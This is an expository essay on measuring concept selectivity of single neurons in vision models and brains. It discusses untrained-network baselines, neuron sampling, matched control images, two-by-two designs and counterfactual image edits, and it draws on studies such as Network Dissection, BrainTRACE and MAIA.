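### The same search in an untrained network

A network with random weights has learned nothing about sailboats, so running the same search on it shows how much selectivity can come from the images and the network's structure alone. Baek, Song and colleagues searched for face-selective units in an untrained AlexNet (*Face detection in untrained deep neural networks*, 2021). They used 200 pictures each of faces, hands, horns, flowers, chairs and scrambled faces, controlling for simple properties such as brightness, contrast, size and position. They counted each position in a channel's activation map as a separate unit, which gave 43,264 units in the last convolutional layer.

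On average, 250 of these units responded more strongly to faces than to every other kind of picture, with p-values below 0.001. Baek and colleagues didn't correct for the number of units, but by chance only about 22 units would significantly prefer faces to one other kind of picture, and fewer would prefer them to all five. The units also preferred new faces, including some from other collections. The reported effect sizes imply an AUC of at least 0.73 for these faces. A search through 1,000 ImageNet classes found selective units for 39 of them.

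Dipani and Ratan Murty reached the opposite conclusion. They tested 20 untrained networks, covering four architectures, with 288 pictures each of faces, bodies, scenes and other categories. They counted a unit as selective if it responded more strongly to one category than to each of the others, with a t-statistic above 7. Every trained network had selective units for faces, bodies and scenes, but no untrained network had them for all three, though some may have had them for one or two. At a lower threshold of 3, the untrained networks had selective units, but those units' preferences didn't consistently carry over to new images.

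The two studies' findings differ less than their conclusions suggest. With 288 pictures per category, a t-statistic of 7 corresponds to an effect size of 0.58 and an AUC of about 0.66, and a t-statistic of 3 to an AUC of about 0.57. The threshold used by Baek and colleagues corresponds to an AUC of about 0.60. A unit with only a weak preference for faces can therefore count as face-selective in one study but not in the other. The least selective of Bocini's ten neurons has an effect size of over 4.

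Counting selective units can also be misleading. When Baek and colleagues trained AlexNet on ImageNet with an added class of faces, it had fewer face-selective units than the untrained network, but those units were more selective. A comparison with an untrained network should therefore include the highest selectivity scores as well as the number of units above a threshold.

Neither study shows how an untrained CLIP would score on Bocini's images. Both used pictures that researchers had matched for simple visual properties, whereas web photographs of fire tend to be bright orange against a dark background. Random filters might separate fire photographs from others quite well. Bocini reports no such baseline, but it would be easy to get one by giving the same architecture random weights, showing it the same images and recording the best S among its 2,560 channels. If that were 0.95 for fire,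 a score of 0.96 in the trained model would be little evidence that training had produced a fire neuron.

### Human neurons in a single session

The best-known selective neurons in the human brain were also found by searching. In the 2005 recordings, responsive units reacted to only 2.8% of the pictures on average. But the patients saw each picture several times, and some studies suggest that repeated viewing can make neurons more selective.

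*Distributed representation of visual objects by single neurons in the human brain* (2015) therefore used a single, more naturalistic session in which people viewed and discriminated objects. Across 432 neurons in the hippocampus and amygdala, two parts of the medial temporal lobe, the average fraction of objects encoded was 26%. In the hippocampus, 28% of neurons encoded several objects and 18% encoded only one. The figures for the amygdala were 30% and 19%.

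Repeated viewing may not account for the whole difference between 2.8% and 26%, because the 2005 study used a strict definition of a response, and a looser one would have given a higher percentage. Repetition can't affect a trained image model, because its weights stay the same however many times it processes a picture. But in both brains and models, a few neurons chosen for their selectivity can give a misleading impression of the rest.

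More recent recordings suggest another reason a neuron's apparent selectivity may depend on the search. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory in the human amygdala* analysed 3,173 neurons and found that they responded to objects within a particular region of visual feature space, a result that held for new images. Such a neuron will look selective for a category if most of the category's pictures fall inside its region and most of the controls fall outside.

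## How are neurons chosen to cover different kinds of concept?

A computer can screen thousands of neurons in minutes, but people can examine only a few closely. In the user study for *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), volunteers took an average of 25 minutes to work through two neurons, so the researchers tested only two. With samples this small, the results depend heavily on which neurons a researcher picks.

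Ten animal neurons would make a poor benchmark, because a test that works well for animals may not work for text, gestures or places. A photograph of a puppy usually shows the whole animal in the middle of the frame, and images without puppies are easy to find. A raised hand always comes with a person, so the controls need to include people with their hands down. Australia has no single appearance, so its concept images could show maps, flags or kangaroos, and a researcher would have to decide whether an unmarked beach belongs with them or with the controls. Arabic writing may fill a page or appear on one small sign, so the choice between max and mean pooling could matter more than it does for puppies.

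Diversity sampling means fixing a list of categories first and then taking neurons from each one.

### One neuron from each of ten categories

Bocini used earlier literature, pre-screening and a deliberate spread across categories to choose ten neurons, one from each of ten categories:

| Concept | Channel | Category |
|---|---|---|
| Trump | 89 | Political figures |
| Arabic alphabet | 479 | Text/language |
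| Puppies | 355 | Animals |
| Sailboat | 363 | Objects |
| Fire | 297 | Natural elements |
| Australia | 513 | Geography |
| Droplets | 967 | Phenomena |
| Raised hand | 1116 | Gestures |
| Mushroom | 1157 | Biological forms |
| Fashion model | 1424 | Human figures |

This range of concepts supports the claim that a single layer of CLIP contains neurons that separate concept images from controls for things as different as fire and Arabic script. One well-tested neuron per concept is enough to support this claim. But the ten neurons were picked for their high selectivity, so they can't show how common such neurons are among the other 2,550.

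The categories also overlap. Trump and the fashion model are both human figures, puppies are as much a biological form as mushrooms are, and fire could also be classed as a phenomenon. Each category has exactly one neuron, so the list would look the same if Bocini had chosen ten neurons first and then found a category for each.

A bigger problem is that testing one neuron per category can't separate the effect of the category from the quirks of that neuron. Bocini scored how well people recognised each neuron's concept in images that strongly activated it. The sailboat neuron scored 0.83 and the puppy neuron 0.20. Objects may be easier to recognise in these images than animals, or this puppy neuron may just be unusual. The three neurons for concepts involving people scored 0.44, 0.61 and 0.84, so even neurons for related concepts can differ a lot.

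### Random neurons from a layer

For their main benchmark, Kopf and colleagues chose 50 neurons per network at random from one layer, rather than by concept. For CLIP-Dissect on ResNet18, the AUCs had a standard deviation of 0.11, which gives a standard error of 0.11/√50, or about 0.016, for the average. A random sample can therefore give a fairly precise average for a layer, including neurons that are uninteresting or hard to interpret.

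Random sampling is much less useful for comparing kinds of concept, because a small sample can miss the rare ones. If 1% of a layer's neurons respond to text, a random sample of 50 has about a 60% chance of containing none of them. A researcher would need to sample about 300 neurons for a 95% chance of including at least one, and about 1,000 to expect ten.

Researchers who sample from a whole network must also decide whether to give equal weight to each layer or to each unit, because later layers of convolutional networks usually have more channels. A simple random draw gives every unit equal weight. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, weighted layers equally by picking a layer at random and then a unit within it, aiming for 84 units from each of nine models. In a network with layers of 64 and 2,048 channels,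 this makes each channel in the small layer 32 times as likely to be chosen as one in the large layer. Both methods are reasonable, but they can produce different results for the same network.

Zimmermann and colleagues showed people nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it, then asked which of two new images would activate it more. With natural images, people were right about 80% of the time for every model, compared with 50% for guessing. The models ranged from 6.8 million to 89 million parameters, and some were trained on 400 million images instead of about one million, but neither larger models nor more training images made the average unit easier to understand.

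### Every neuron against a fixed list

A third option is to test every neuron in a layer. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, compared every convolutional channel with all 1,197 concepts in Broden, the collection with labelled pixels. Broden has six categories:

| Category | Concepts | Average images per concept |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 468 | 38 |
| Objects | 584 | 491 |
| Parts | 234 | 854 |
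| Materials | 32 | 1,703 |
| Textures | 47 | 140 |
| Colours | 11 | 59,250 |

The counts add up to 1,376, presumably because some words belong to more than one category. A single pixel can also have several labels, so a pixel on a black cat's leg counts as cat, leg and black.

Researchers can use this design to compare how many neurons in a layer match each kind of concept. In AlexNet, colours and textures were the most common matches in the first two convolutional layers, while more neurons matched objects and parts in the fifth. The counts also depended on training. A network trained to colour black-and-white photographs had almost no colour detectors, which makes sense because it never received colour as input.

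The comparison can only match a neuron to a concept on Broden's list. Broden has no categories for gestures, writing or named people, so a neuron that detected Donald Trump perfectly would at best match something like "person". Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron will score poorly if its concept is missing from the list.

The listed categories also don't have an equal chance of being matched. Each channel gets the label with the highest IoU, and there are 584 objects but only 11 colours. Colours are also harder to match because they cover so much of each picture. Bau and colleagues treat a channel as active in the 0.5% of positions where its activations are highest. If a colour covers a fraction q of all pixels, its overlap with the active region is at most 0.5% of the pixels, and the two regions together cover at least q, so the IoU can't exceed about 0.005/q. The pixels are divided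 among 11 colours, so q averages 9%, which gives a limit of 0.055. A colour that covers more than an eighth of the pixels can't reach the 0.04 needed to count as a match, even if the channel responds to nothing else. The study may therefore undercount colour neurons.

Human ratings also show the risk of judging a method on one kind of concept. Bau and colleagues took neurons that people could interpret and asked raters whether the automatic labels described them. The raters accepted 71% of the labels in AlexNet's fifth convolutional layer but only 37% in its first, where Broden had too few suitable colours and textures. They accepted 91% and 82%, respectively, of the labels written by people. A benchmark of object neurons alone would have missed most of this weakness in the automatic labels.

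Some exhaustive studies drop neurons that have no good label. *From Colors to Classes* (2025) used CLIP-Dissect to label neurons in vision transformers and kept only those whose labels passed a threshold, an average of 309 per layer in a CLIP model. The remaining labels are more trustworthy, but any comparison between categories applies only to neurons that CLIP-Dissect could label well.

### Neurons that recur across models

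Researchers can also define two groups of neurons without referring to concepts. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (Dravid, Bahri and colleagues, 2026) compares neurons that recur in separately trained models, called Rosetta neurons, with neurons that don't.

To find Rosetta neurons in vision models, researchers used ImageNet class names to generate 50,000 images with one model, then ran the images through another. They correlated the activations of every neuron in the first model with those of every neuron in the second, comparing corresponding positions in each image. Two neurons counted as a match if each was the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model.

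The number of Rosetta neurons grew more slowly than the total number of neurons, in proportion to the total raised to a power of about 0.5 to 0.7. The vision models had between 40,000 and 600,000 neurons. Over that 15-fold range, the number of Rosetta neurons would grow only 4- to 7-fold, so their share would fall to between 26% and 44% of its starting value. Untrained networks had very few matches and no such trend, which suggests that the pattern comes from learning. But DINOv3, a model whose training constrains its intermediate layers, showed no clear trend.

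Dravid and colleagues then tested whether Rosetta neurons were easier to interpret. For each model size, they took five separate groups of 100 Rosetta neurons and five groups of 100 other neurons. They showed the language model GPT-5.4 the 20 images that activated each neuron most, with the active regions highlighted, and asked whether a single visual feature explained them all. As OpenCLIP models grew, GPT-5.4 found a single feature for a larger share of the Rosetta neurons and a smaller share of the others. DINOv2 and the image-generating models showed the same pattern.

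This is good evidence of a difference between the groups, but weaker evidence of how selective either group is. GPT-5.4 saw only the top 20 of 50,000 images and no controls, so it could easily miss a second, unrelated concept further down the ranking. Fewer neurons passed when it saw more images, but the gap between the groups stayed about the same from 2 images to 50. In a separate check, it was 79% accurate at predicting which of ten new images would activate a neuron, compared with 50% for guessing. Whether a neuron counts as selective also depends on how broad a concept can be. As Dravid and colleagues point out, a neuron that responds to cats and dogs represents one concept if mammals count as a concept, but two if each species is a separate concept.

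The choice of comparison neurons also leaves some room for doubt. Dravid and colleagues say they drew them at random from all the non-Rosetta neurons in a model. If Rosetta neurons are more common in some layers than others, part of the difference between the two groups could come from the layer. And since the images came from ImageNet classes, a neuron for a particular politician might have no match because almost nothing in the images activated it.

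These findings could help explain why Zimmermann and colleagues saw no benefit from scale. As models grow, a random sample of neurons will contain a smaller share of Rosetta neurons, so any improvement in them could disappear in the average. This explanation is tentative because the two studies used different models and measures.

### A stratified sample

To compare kinds of concept, a study needs several concepts in each category and several neurons for each concept. With invented numbers, the procedure could look like this:

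1. Define six categories, such as animals, objects, places, text, gestures and textures.
2. Choose five concepts in each category before looking at any activations, for a total of 30.
3. Collect 60 images of each concept and suitable controls, and set half of them aside.
4. For each concept, keep the four neurons with the highest AUC on the first half, for a total of 120 neurons. If a neuron has already been used for another concept, take the next one.
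5. Draw 60 more neurons at random from the same layer, and pair each with whichever of the 30 concepts it separates best on the first half of the images.
6. Score all 180 neurons on the held-out images, and report each category separately.

The random group shows how the chosen neurons differ from ordinary ones in the same layer. Without it, a reader might mistake the average of the 120 chosen neurons for the average of the layer. The researcher should also report concepts for which no neuron scored well. If the researcher found a selective neuron for each of the five animals but for only one of the five gestures, that would be a finding about the layer, or possibly about the images.

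Written definitions matter because people may disagree about which category a neuron belongs in. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) describes this kind of sorting as inherently subjective and defines each category in advance. "Line", for example, covers any straight or curved linear structure within an image patch.

The number of concepts usually matters more than the number of neurons. Suppose scores vary between concepts in the same category with a standard deviation of 0.10, and between neurons for the same concept by another 0.10. With c concepts per category and k neurons per concept, the standard error of a category's average is:

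√(0.10²/c + 0.10²/(c × k))

| Concepts per category | Neurons per concept | Standard error | Difference needed between two categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.141 | 0.39 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.050 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.047 | 0.13 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.039 | 0.11 |

The last column gives the smallest difference that would be statistically significant at the 5% level. Doubling the neurons per concept from four to eight barely lowers it. Testing ten concepts with two neurons each lowers it more than testing five with four, although both use 20 neurons. With only one neuron per concept, a researcher couldn't estimate the two standard deviations from the data.

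One person would still need 37.5 hours to judge all 180 neurons, at 25 minutes for every two, so a study with human raters would probably have to use a smaller sample from each category.

### Counting distinct concepts

A large sample of neurons may still cover few concepts if many of them respond to the same one, like the six "snowy mountain" neurons in the SUN2012 study. *AutoPsych* (Issa, Liu and Klindt, 2026) proposes a way to measure this without labels, using models such as DreamSim in place of human volunteers. These models imitate human judgements of how similar two pictures look.

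The odd-one-out test measures how visually consistent a single neuron's most activating images are. An extension, cross-odd-one-out (xO3), measures the diversity of a set of neurons, which roughly indicates how many distinct concepts the set covers. A set of six neurons for snowy mountains should score much lower than a set with neurons for sailboats, fire and mushrooms. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* includes a related measure of redundancy within a set of concepts.

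xO3 doesn't need words, so it can include neurons for patterns that are hard to name. But it measures differences in appearance, which don't always match differences in concept. A fire and a sunset can look alike, and a photograph of a sailboat looks nothing like the word "sailboat". Ten neurons for very different-looking animals might also score well, so the measure can't replace a list of categories.

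### Variety within a concept's images

The images of each concept need variety too. In one version of CLIP, neuron 624 responds most to butterflies. The model also has attention heads, later components that combine information from different positions in the image. *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition* (2025) found that neuron 624 combined with one of these heads responds most to butterflies on clothing. Photographs of only live butterflies on flowers would not reveal this.

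Suppose a researcher tests a sailboat neuron with five images of each of six kinds:

| Kind of image | Images above the threshold |
|---|---|
| Photographs from the side | 5 of 5 |
| Photographs from the air | 2 of 5 |
| Photographs of boats on trailers | 1 of 5 |
| Paintings | 4 of 5 |
| Line drawings | 3 of 5 |
| The written word "sailboat" | 0 of 5 |

In this invented example, the overall hit rate is 50%. If all 30 images had been photographs from the side, it would probably have been close to 100%, and the researcher would have had no reason to doubt the label. The results for each kind of image are more informative than either overall rate, but they are rough, because even five hits out of five are compatible with a true rate as low as 55%.

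Whether an image of a concept's written name counts as an image of the concept is a matter of definition. The choice can matter for neurons such as OpenAI's finance neuron, which responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs. Reporting the results for written names separately lets readers apply either definition.

Similar images also give less information than the same number of independent ones. If the activations for any two images in a set have a correlation of ρ, the average over n images is as precise as the average over n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent images. With 30 images and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three independent images.

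Generated images are especially likely to lack variety, and the prompt can make this worse. For ImageNet concepts, Kopf and colleagues found an average CLIP similarity of 0.84 between SDXL images of the same concept with the prompt "photo of", and 0.89 with the close-up prompt. The close-up images were slightly more realistic but somewhat less varied.

Kopf and colleagues generated images for "pug", "ladybug" and increasingly general terms for each, up to "entity", and found no relationship between how general a term was and how varied its images were. They tested only these two series of terms, but the result suggests that a researcher who wants images of several kinds of sailboat should ask for each kind explicitly instead of using a broader term.

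The controls need the same mix of styles as the concept images. Suppose a neuron responds only to line drawings, whatever they depict. If five of the 30 sailboat images were drawings and none of the controls were, its AUC for "sailboat" would be 0.58. If all 30 were drawings, it would be 1.

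## Is the neuron responding to the concept or to something else in the same pictures?

Most photographs of sailboats contain water and most control photographs don't, so an ordinary comparison measures the effects of both together. A simple model shows how much each contributes. Suppose a neuron's activation rises by α if a picture contains a boat and by β if it contains water. Every concept image has a boat and no control does, so the difference between the mean activations is:

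α + β × (share of boat images with water − share of controls with water)

Suppose a boat raises a neuron's activation by α = 1 and water raises it by β = 2, and water appears in 90% of the boat images and 20% of the controls. The difference in mean activation between the two sets is 1 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.4, of which 1.4 comes from water. A neuron that responds only to water (α = 0) would still show a difference of 1.4. If nothing else affected its activation, its AUC for separating boat images from controls would be 0.85.

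If 90% of the controls also contain water, the second term becomes zero, and the difference is 1.0 for the first neuron and 0 for the water neuron. But sky, horizons and harbours each add their own term, and matching the controls on water may not remove those terms.

### Choosing control images

Different control images test different rival explanations. The table shows how a neuron that responds only to water would score against five kinds of control set if 90% of the sailboat images contained water. The percentages of control images that contain water are invented.

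| Control images | Explanation they help to rule out | Share with water | AUC of a water neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random photographs | The neuron responds strongly to most pictures | 10% | 0.90 |
| Other categories, such as fires and puppies | It responds to any prominent object | 5% | 0.93 |
| Photographs with similar brightness, contrast and colour | It responds to blue, or to a bright background | 30% | 0.80 |
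| Close relatives, such as motorboats and rowing boats | It responds to boats in general, or to their surroundings | 95% | 0.48 |
| The usual setting without the concept, such as empty seas | It responds to the setting | 100% | 0.45 |

The water neuron looks selective for sailboats against the first three control sets but fails against the other two, motorboats and empty seas. Those two sets can give different results for another neuron. One that responds equally to all boats would score about 0.5 against motorboats, which might suggest that boats don't affect it, but close to 1 against empty seas. Researchers should therefore report a separate AUC for each kind of control. If half the controls were random photographs and half were empty seas, the water neuron would score 0.68, the average of its two results, and the score wouldn't show which half it had failed on.

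Bocini matched the controls on visual complexity, but the thesis doesn't mention matching them on water or setting. In the worked example for the sailboat neuron, people were asked to name the main object in the images, and their answers included "water".

The neuron's selectivity score of 1.000 isn't enough to establish whether it responds to the concept or to something else in the same pictures. Suppose 27 of 30 sailboat photographs contain water, none of 30 controls do, and a neuron gives one fixed activation for water and zero otherwise. Its true AUC is 0.95, but its effect size is 4.17, which Bocini's formula converts to a score of 0.998. If all 30 sailboat photographs contained water, as they easily could in a web search, a neuron that responds only to water could score 1.000.

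### A two-by-two test

A fuller test varies the boat and the water independently, which requires four kinds of picture. Here are invented mean activations for four neurons:

| Images | Boat neuron | Water neuron | Needs both | Needs either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on water | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Boat on land | 2.8 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 2.8 |
| Water, no boat | 0.3 | 2.8 | 0.2 | 2.9 |
| Neither | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
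| *Effect of a boat on water* | 2.7 | 0.2 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| *Effect of a boat on land* | 2.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2.7 |

An ordinary screen compares pictures of boats on water with pictures of neither, so it can't distinguish between neurons that respond to boats, to water, to either, or only to both together. Adding pictures of empty seas shows that the water neuron responds without a boat, but the boat neuron and the one that needs both still look almost identical. The neuron that responds to either would seem not to respond to boats, because the water already activates it. Telling all four apart also requires pictures of boats on land, which show whether a neuron responds to a boat without water.

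The interaction is the difference between the last two rows. It is zero for the first two neurons, 2.6 for the one that needs both and −2.6 for the one that needs either. With 30 images of each kind and a standard deviation of 0.6 within each, the standard error of the interaction is about 0.22, which is small enough to tell these neurons apart but too large to detect an interaction of 0.3.

An interaction between two features describes the neuron's output but may reveal little about how the network produces it. If a boat and water each add 1.5 to the neuron's input and the network subtracts 1.6 before applying ReLU, the output is 1.4 for both together and zero for either alone. The neuron appears to need both, although it only adds up evidence. Max pooling can create the opposite pattern. If one position in the activation map responds to the boat and another to the water, the pooled activation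 is the larger of the two values rather than their sum, so the neuron appears to need only one of them.

Real pictures of boats on land can also mislead, because a sailboat on a trailer usually has its sail down. A neuron that detects sails would barely respond to it, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the neuron responds only when the picture contains water. Ideally, the two pictures would show the same boat, with only the water changed.

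### Removing the concept from a picture

A counterfactual image is a version of a picture in which someone has added or removed the concept and kept the rest as similar as possible. For example, if a supposed boat neuron's activation stays high after the boat is removed, something else in the picture must be enough to activate it.

Comparing each picture with its own edited version also removes much of the variation between pictures. If the activations of originals and edits have the same spread and a correlation of 0.8, a researcher can measure the average change as precisely with 20 pairs as with two unrelated sets of 100 pictures each.

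In *From Activation to Specificity*, Golbari, Wasserman and colleagues (2026) built BrainTRACE, an automated test of this kind for the human brain. They used the Natural Scenes Dataset, in which people each viewed about 10,000 photographs while a functional MRI scanner recorded changes in blood oxygen related to brain activity. They tested 260 concepts using data from the four people who had completed every session.

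Scanning these people again for every new picture would be impractical, so most of the test uses predicted responses. A model trained on the recordings takes any image and predicts the response of each voxel. For each concept, the procedure is as follows:

1. A language model writes prompts and an image generator draws 200 pictures of the concept, plus 100 held-out ones.
2. The language model proposes ten rival concepts that resemble the target or tend to accompany it but don't require it. For a person surfing, these might include a man fishing, a beach and a wave. The generator draws ten pictures of each.
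3. For 50 of the concept images and 20 of the held-out ones, the language model proposes ten small edits that would remove or replace the concept. An image editor carries them out.
4. A vision-language model checks the rival and edited pictures and discards those that still show the concept. This leaves about 80 to 100 rival pictures and 400 to 500 edited ones.

BrainTRACE then calculates two scores for each voxel. The first is the mean response to the concept images minus the mean response to the ten rival pictures that activate the voxel most. The second is the average difference between the response to each concept image and the response to whichever of its edits activates the voxel most. The specificity score is the average of the two.

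It makes sense to test a label against its strongest rival because one successful alternative is enough to undermine it. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3.0 for a sailboat, 0.4 when an editor removes the boat, 0.5 when a motorboat replaces it and 2.8 when a white tent on a raft replaces it. The tent lowers the activation by only 0.2, which suggests that the neuron responds to white triangles. Averaging the three edits would hide this, because the average drop is about 1.8.

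The rule is strict, though, and a voxel with a negative score may still have a considerable preference for the concept. If the responses to 90 rival pictures follow a normal distribution, the top ten will average about 1.7 standard deviations above the mean of all 90. If the responses to concept images have the same spread, a voxel needs an AUC of about 0.89 against the rivals to get a first score above zero.

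### How many brain regions passed

Golbari and colleagues first tested regions found by MindSimulator, a method that ranks voxels by their predicted response to images of a concept. In one volunteer, 73.4% of these regions responded to the concept but had a negative specificity score on the evaluation images, so the researchers counted them as false positives. They say that one region the MindSimulator paper presented as representing surfing probably responds to water, people or body posture.

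BrainTRACE selects voxels by specificity and reports no region for a concept if the score is negative on the first set of images. On the evaluation images, 38.7% of concepts passed and 23% failed. The remaining 38% had no reported region. About 37% of the regions BrainTRACE reported were therefore false positives by its own standard.

The next table gives average scores for each method's 50 best concepts across the four volunteers, with 100 voxels per region. Scores are in standard deviations of a voxel's responses to the recorded photographs.

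| Method | Response to concept images (predicted) | Score against rivals (predicted) | Score against rivals (recorded) | Score against edits (predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest activation | 2.76 | 0.08 | 0.18 | 0.44 |
| MindSimulator | 1.89 | −0.44 | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| BrainTRACE | 2.05 | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.98 |

BrainTRACE has an advantage here because it chooses voxels using the same kinds of score, although on different images. The more informative result may be that MindSimulator's regions fail, on average, only against the generated rivals. They pass against the edits and the rivals in the recorded photographs, where many of the proposed rivals appear rarely or not at all. Much of the false positive rate therefore depends on which rivals the researchers include.

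Golbari and colleagues also compared each region's score for its own concept with its scores for other concepts. Of 260 concept-volunteer pairs, 101 were significant at the 5% level for edited images and 47 for rivals in the recorded data. Chance alone would produce about 13. The second count is lower partly because the recordings include few suitable photographs.

The main weakness is the use of predicted responses. If nearly every surfer in the recorded photographs was in water, the prediction model has little basis for separating the response to surfers from the response to water, and its predictions for a surfer on dry land could be wrong. The regions for some broad categories are at least in the expected places. Of the 100 voxels most specific to faces, 90% were in known face regions, and 99% of those most specific to written words were in known word regions.

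An artificial network avoids this problem because researchers can run the edited image through the network itself. BrainTRACE takes about two hours per concept on one high-end graphics processor, so a similar test of ten CLIP neurons would probably take less than a day.

### Edited images in artificial networks

Zaigrajew and colleagues tested neurons in a ResNet50 trained on scene photographs. They used an image editor to remove the object named in a neuron's label and keep the rest of the scene. Removing a volcano reduced one neuron's activation to nearly zero, as did removing a steam train for another. Removing or altering a barometer reduced a third neuron's activation less completely. These examples are good evidence that the labelled object affects the neuron's activation in those pictures, but they don't show how often neurons' labels would pass this test.

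Ji and colleagues generated new pictures from their labels, which is a weaker test because there is no matching picture without the concept. These pictures activated ResNet-50 neurons at an average rate of 86%, compared with 58% for pictures generated from CLIP-Dissect's labels.

Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues (2024) automated the whole investigation in *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*. They gave the vision-language model GPT-4V tools for finding a neuron's most activating photographs, generating new pictures and editing existing ones. Their system, MAIA, writes short programs to run experiments and uses the activations to choose the next one. In one experiment it compared a bow tie on a pet with one on a child, and in another it added antelope horns to a horse.

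Real neurons have no known correct descriptions to check against, so the researchers also built 85 synthetic neurons using an object detector. Some responded to one concept, some to either of two (such as trains or instruments), and some to one concept only when another was present (such as a dog with a leash). Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's 73% of the time. On a subset of neurons that experts had also described using the same tools, judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to the experts' 53% of the time.

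A more practical test used pictures of four dog breeds. In the training pictures, each breed usually appeared against a particular background, and the test pictures changed the pairings. MAIA examined 50 neurons in a ResNet-18 and kept 22 that it judged to respond to a breed whatever the background. The researchers then trained a simple classifier on different sets of neurons, still using the unbalanced pictures:

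| Neurons used | Accuracy with changed backgrounds |
|---|---|
| All 512 | 73.1% |
| The 50 that MAIA examined | 77.9% |
| 22 at random | 70.5% |
| 22 chosen by a standard statistical method | 75.7% |
| 22 chosen by MAIA | 83.7% |

When the statistical method could use balanced pictures, its 22 neurons reached 86.5%. MAIA came close to that without using any balanced pictures, which is good evidence that its experiments could separate many of the breed neurons from the background neurons. But Rott Shaham and colleagues warn that MAIA still needs human supervision because it tends to favour its existing hypothesis and draw conclusions from too few images.

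A successor called SAIA, described in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues, 2025), keeps the concept and changes what accompanies it. It generates one set of pictures showing the concept with a suspected cue and another showing the concept without the cue. This corresponds to comparing boats on water with boats on land in the two-by-two test. If the two sets' scores are too similar, SAIA revises its hypothesis and runs more experiments.

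Li and colleagues applied SAIA to whole models rather than single neurons. In a version of CLIP, pictures of scientists matched the word "scientist" better if they showed a traditional laboratory, and pictures of teachers matched "teacher" better if they showed a classroom. They also built 130 test models with known dependencies, such as a bird detector that gives birds lower scores away from beaches. A language model judged SAIA's descriptions closer to the truth than those of a MAIA-style agent only about 60% of the time.

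The gap was wider for combinations of cues. Five other models needed two cues at once, such as a bench that was both wooden and on a beach, and SAIA found both cues in 80% of cases. For another five models, either cue was enough, and SAIA found both in 20% of cases. The MAIA-style agent never found both in either group. Li and colleagues suggest that the search stops once it finds one sufficient cue. An explanation of a neuron that responds to either boats or water could therefore easily mention only one of them.

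Agents of this kind are still in use. *AnyBottle* (2026) includes one that can generate and edit images and is asked for its conclusion after 25 rounds.

### Bodies or shapes?

A picture can show a boat without water or water without a boat, but it is harder to separate a concept from its own shape to test which one a neuron responds to. In *Parallel Backpropagation for Shared-Feature Visualization*, Lappe, Bognár and colleagues (2024) studied this problem in two areas of the macaque brain that respond more to bodies than to objects.

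Researchers showed monkeys 475 pictures of a computer-generated macaque in many poses on a plain grey background. For each recording channel, they used only these body pictures to train a model that predicted the response from ResNet-50 features. They then ran 6,857 pictures of objects through each model, selected objects with high or low predicted responses, and recorded the monkeys' actual responses to them. All the objects had the same grey background, so scenery could not explain the results.

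Models trained on responses to bodies, but not on responses to objects, were used to predict responses to objects. Their predictions had a significant positive correlation with the real responses in 93.7% of channels in one area and 95.3% in the other. The features that predicted responses to bodies must therefore also have carried information about objects.

To identify the shared features, Lappe and colleagues paired each highly activating object with a similar body picture and highlighted the parts that contributed most to the similarity. Long object parts often matched arms or shoulders, and others matched tails, heads or torsos. Some compact objects matched a crouching monkey with no limbs sticking out. A few objects activated a channel strongly without resembling any of its preferred body pictures, so shared features explain only some of the responses.

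Two details of the design limit the conclusion. The researchers chose objects with extreme predicted responses, which makes a correlation easier to detect than with random objects. Each channel also recorded several neurons together, so one neuron could have responded to bodies and its neighbour to long objects.

Earlier studies also suggest that face cells respond to visual features that aren't unique to faces. Vinken and colleagues predicted the cells' responses to faces with a model trained only on pictures of other things, and Bardon and colleagues generated images that strongly activated face cells but didn't look like faces to people. More recent work by Shi and colleagues challenges the idea that face cells process faces and objects in the same way, so the question isn't settled.

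A two-by-two test can help show whether such cells respond to bodies or to a limb-like shape. It includes a forked branch, which has the shape without a body, and a tightly curled monkey, which is a body without visible limbs. If the branch activates the cell and the curled monkey doesn't, "limb-like shape" is the better explanation because it predicts both results. The cell can still be accurately called "body-selective" if it responds more to bodies than to ordinary objects on average.

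Even a neuron that detected bodies perfectly would have to use shape, texture or some other visible property, so dependence on shape doesn't by itself count against the concept. A response to examples that look nothing alike is stronger evidence for a concept. OpenAI's finance neuron responds to both piggy banks and strings of dollar signs, which a single shape could hardly explain. Useful tests for the sailboat neuron would include tents and other white triangles, as well as sailboats with their sails down.

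### What edited and matched images can miss

An image editor asked to remove a boat may also blur the water or shift the colours, or it may leave part of the mast. Zaigrajew and colleagues found that some edits failed to remove the object and others introduced artefacts, so an unexpected result could come from a wrong label or a bad edit. MAIA's editor had similar problems, and Rott Shaham and colleagues told it to replace things instead of deleting them, for example to swap a bow tie for a plain shirt.

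*Uncovering Faithfulness Gaps in VLMs via Explanation-Driven Counterfactual Testing* (2026) describes an automatic check of image edits. A detector finds the object, a second model outlines it, and a program accepts the edit only if enough has changed inside the outline and very little outside it. This catches changes elsewhere in the picture but not an unnatural patch where the object used to be.

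A control edit can help show whether the edited patch itself lowers the activation. If removing the boat lowers the activation from 3.0 to 0.4 and removing a buoy of similar size lowers it only to 2.8, the editing itself probably explains little of the drop. Adding a boat to an empty sea is another useful check, because an artefact that suppresses the neuron would exaggerate the effect of removing a boat but reduce the effect of adding one. If adding a boat raises the activation about as much as removing one lowers it, the results are hard to explain by artefacts alone.

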